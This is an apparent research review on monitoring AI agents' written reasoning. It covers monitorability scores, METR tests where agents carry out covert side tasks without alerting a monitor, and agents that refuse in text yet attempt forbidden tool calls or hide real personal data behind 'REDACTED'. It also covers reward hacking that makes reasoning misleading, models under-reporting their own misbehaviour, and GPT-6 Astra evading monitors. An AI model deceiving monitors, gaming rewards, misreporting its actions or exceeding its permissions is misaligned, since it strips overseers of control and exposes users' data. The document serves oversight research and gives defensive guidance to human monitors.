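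Monitoring an agent's stated reasoning can fail even when the reasoning affects its actions, and can work even when it doesn't. The corridor agent moves left whenever it writes "red", so its move depends on its text, but a monitor that takes the text at face value will predict the wrong move every time. If an agent's hypothesis and move both depend on the board, and neither affects the other, a monitor can still predict the move from the hypothesis. But those predictions may fail in unusual situations, where monitoring matters most.

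### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

Li and colleagues present two case studies to show that researchers can't infer one property from the other. In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step, or something closely tied to it, influences the verdict.

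A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, but their verdicts matched the human labels only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for copying it. The jury accepted this claim, which was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. An independent expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels, so the jury probably had enough information but failed to use it.

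In the second study, DeepSeek-14B answered exam questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so it remains unknown whether the reasoning reflects how the hint worked. The monitor may not have needed the reasoning, because a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. METR's 2025 clue experiment is a better example of reasoning that is useful to a monitor even though the model doesn't depend on it. Its detector caught nearly all uses of a clue, even when the model could use the clue without writing anything.

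### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning text to be useful to monitors. First, because opaque serial depth is limited, a model has to use text as working memory on hard enough tasks, and a monitor can read that text. METR's clue experiment supports this. Second, a model may tend to reason in writing even on easier tasks that don't require it.

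The first reason doesn't apply to a harmful action as simple as a single tool call, which an agent may choose without writing anything about it. It also depends on the agent's working text staying in a language the monitor understands, and developers can weaken it by building models that compute more before they need to write.

### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a score that compares runs with and without something that induces misbehaviour, such as a hint in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the formula:

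score = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

TPR = min(1, share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags / *R*)

*R* = (misbehaviour rate with the hint − rate without it) / rate with the hint

TNR₁ is the share of well-behaved runs with the hint that the monitor does not flag, and TNR₀ is the share of all runs without the hint that it does not flag. *R* adjusts for runs in which the model would have misbehaved without the hint. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of runs with the hint and 15% of runs without it. *R* is then (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. If the monitor flags 30% of the misbehaving runs with the hint, TPR is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. If it also flags 4% of the well-behaved runs with the hint and 4% of all runs without it, TNR₁ and TNR₀ are both 0.96, and the score is 0.40 × 0.96, or about 0.38.

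A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. When *R* is 1, flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 18% of the misbehaviour with no false alarms scores only 0.18. A supervisor therefore needs the detection and false-alarm rates as well as the score.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) covers agents doing longer tasks. Each agent received a main task, such as a programming exercise, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The monitor knew only about the main task. METR set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs with no side task.

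The monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they could read only its actions, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. (METR's summary puts the gain at more than 50 percentage points, but the difference between these rates is 28.) Access to reasoning helped much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors already caught it very often from its actions alone.

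More capable models were better monitors, but also better at completing the side task unnoticed. Some monitors noticed the unrelated action but dismissed it. GPT-4o, for instance, noticed an agent running a program that looks for weaknesses in Linux, but decided this could be part of the main task. The experiment used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and the agents had no special training in hiding what they did, so the catch rates may not hold for other agents.

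### Refusing in text after making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a request in words also refrain from acting on it. Six models worked with mock tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and users pressed them for forbidden data. One program checked the tool calls against fixed rules, and another checked the final message for a refusal. A "GAP" case is a run in which the agent refuses and reveals no personal data but has attempted a forbidden tool call.

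The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before the user's request. One version was neutral, one stressed safety and one encouraged the use of tools. These are shares of all runs with forbidden requests:

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | GAP, neutral prompt | GAP, safety prompt | GAP, tool-use prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
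| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

The share of refusals that come with a forbidden call is more useful to a monitor than the GAP rate, because an agent can have a GAP rate of zero just by never refusing. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79%), while Claude did so in 7% of its refusals. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

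Claude's rate of forbidden calls was low mostly because it avoided tools, making no calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models attempted something forbidden 76 to 89% of the time.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the tool call as simultaneous, but their program scored the final message, which comes after all the tool calls. An agent may have fetched the records, then recognised the problem and sincerely refused to share them. The GAP cases therefore show that a monitor can't infer from a refusal that the agent never accessed the data, but they don't establish that the agent's text and action conflicted when it acted.

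In other runs, the agent noted a risk and went ahead. A keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs this way, though nobody measured how accurate the search was. In one example, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should follow security practices. It then decided to "let the access controls handle" the matter and requested four passwords and keys, but the system blocked the requests.

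After the warning, Claude wrote that it would proceed with the tools, and it then made the call. A monitor that stopped reading at the warning would have predicted a refusal. In the poker and file-lock results, agents also followed their stated conclusions more closely than the beliefs they had written earlier.

GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal details in its message with "REDACTED" while putting the real values, such as social security numbers, into a tool call. A monitor that reads only the message, or only the tool names, would miss this.

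### How training changes what a monitor can read

Yan and Hewitt studied what happens to a model's reasoning when the training reward doesn't match the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model judged two responses that people had rated equally, and the reward favoured picking the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote code, and the reward favoured solutions that passed only some of the tests. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on the wrong reward and another on the right one, using the same prompts.

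The copies with the wrong reward misbehaved in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the misbehaving runs. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, some models reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code".

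The length task also gives a clearer example of output that depends on reasoning a monitor can't reliably interpret. When the researchers gave this reasoning to an untrained model, the model exceeded the limit about as often as it did with reasoning that openly stated the aim. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, which probably made the answers long, but the monitor usually failed to detect this. Counting the words in the output would have caught every violation.

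To make the reasoning more revealing, Yan and Hewitt had another model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training, adding this description to half of the prompts when the model generated text and removing it when they trained the model on that text. The monitor then flagged 85% of misbehaving runs, up from 18%. Misbehaviour fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mostly exposes misbehaviour rather than preventing it. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task.

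Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a training signal that doesn't require anyone to identify the bad behaviour. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for one prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for each pair is

(1 / output length) × [log *p*(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log(average of *p*(output | prompt, reasoning) over all the pieces)]

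The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other pieces of reasoning. This training signal is close to the reasoning swap in the file-lock task, so it directly rewards the model for making its output depend causally on its reasoning. A penalty for changing which output follows a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from developing a private code.

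The researchers applied this to a small model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on coding tests and conceal it. Cheating fell from 86% to 27% of runs. A monitor caught 37% of the remaining cases, up from 1%, and falsely flagged 4% of honest runs. In a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects, denials fell from 56% to 25%, and the monitor caught 93% of the rest, up from 40%.

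Making a model depend more on its reasoning can therefore make that reasoning more useful to a monitor, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating on the coding tests. Part of the improvement came from better behaviour, because the coding model began writing reasoning that led to correct solutions. Anwar and colleagues deliberately induced all of these failures, so it is unclear whether the method works on failures that arise in ordinary training.

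Training a model to reason more briefly made it harder to monitor. On a set of science questions, the same method restored 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

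OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But in the system card, its longer safety report, OpenAI also reports lower monitorability on its standard tests, in a passage quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*. In another passage, quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for monitors with full context.

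OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and presents this as a sign of better alignment. If the flagging system relies on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could instead be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Press reports attributed the change to Astra's design, which they described as a "looped transformer", but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra is one (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can compute for longer without writing anything. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long chain of thought before they reply, but does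 not mention a looped design.

Astra still writes reasoning and OpenAI still monitors it, but the reasoning is less revealing than before. Davies and Bearman also quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning has "greatly expanded". None of this shows what share of Astra's reasoning appears in readable text, and neither does a monitorability score, which measures how often a monitor detects a behaviour.

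The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report regularly on five conditions that monitoring depends on:

| Condition | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
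| People can read the reasoning | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reasoning adds something to actions | Detection from actions alone, reasoning alone and both together |

An audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed the fifth of five items and partly disclosed the other four. The three companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its own monitorability tests, which may make comparison easier.

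Disclosure doesn't ensure that models stay monitorable. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model anyway. Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes a claim about oversight should state whether each link in the chain from model to reasoning to output to monitor is supported, unsupported or assumed. In their own study of expert hints, they list the link from reasoning to answer as assumed.

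### Rules for people who monitor agents

- Check every tool call and its arguments, even when the agent has refused. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in up to 79% of the runs where it refused.
- Block forbidden calls before they run, and don't expect blocking to discourage attempts. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, blocking cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt, but had no detectable effect on how often agents tried.
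- Have the agent state its next action in a fixed format, then let a program compare the statement with the action. In the poker study, the two rarely differed when agents used an explicit tag, while a search of free text produced many false mismatches. A match doesn't reveal the agent's reasons, however.
- Read the reasoning through to its conclusion. An agent that writes a warning may still decide to go ahead, as Claude did with the passwords.
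- Give the monitor raw reasoning as well as actions, and test whether the reasoning helps on the tasks in question. It raised METR's catch rate for GPT-5 by 28 points, but it was unnecessary in Li and colleagues' study of expert hints.
- Look for changes in what the agent does as well as written changes of mind, because agents often correct course without saying so.
- Don't rely on agents to report themselves. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour. When its use was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that a judge had identified. They never reported their misbehaviour as severe, even when the instructions required or rewarded use of the tool. In one case that was in fact severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did file a report but rated the severity as low.
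- Repeat these tests with every new model and after further training. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments a flawed reward was enough to make reasoning misleading.
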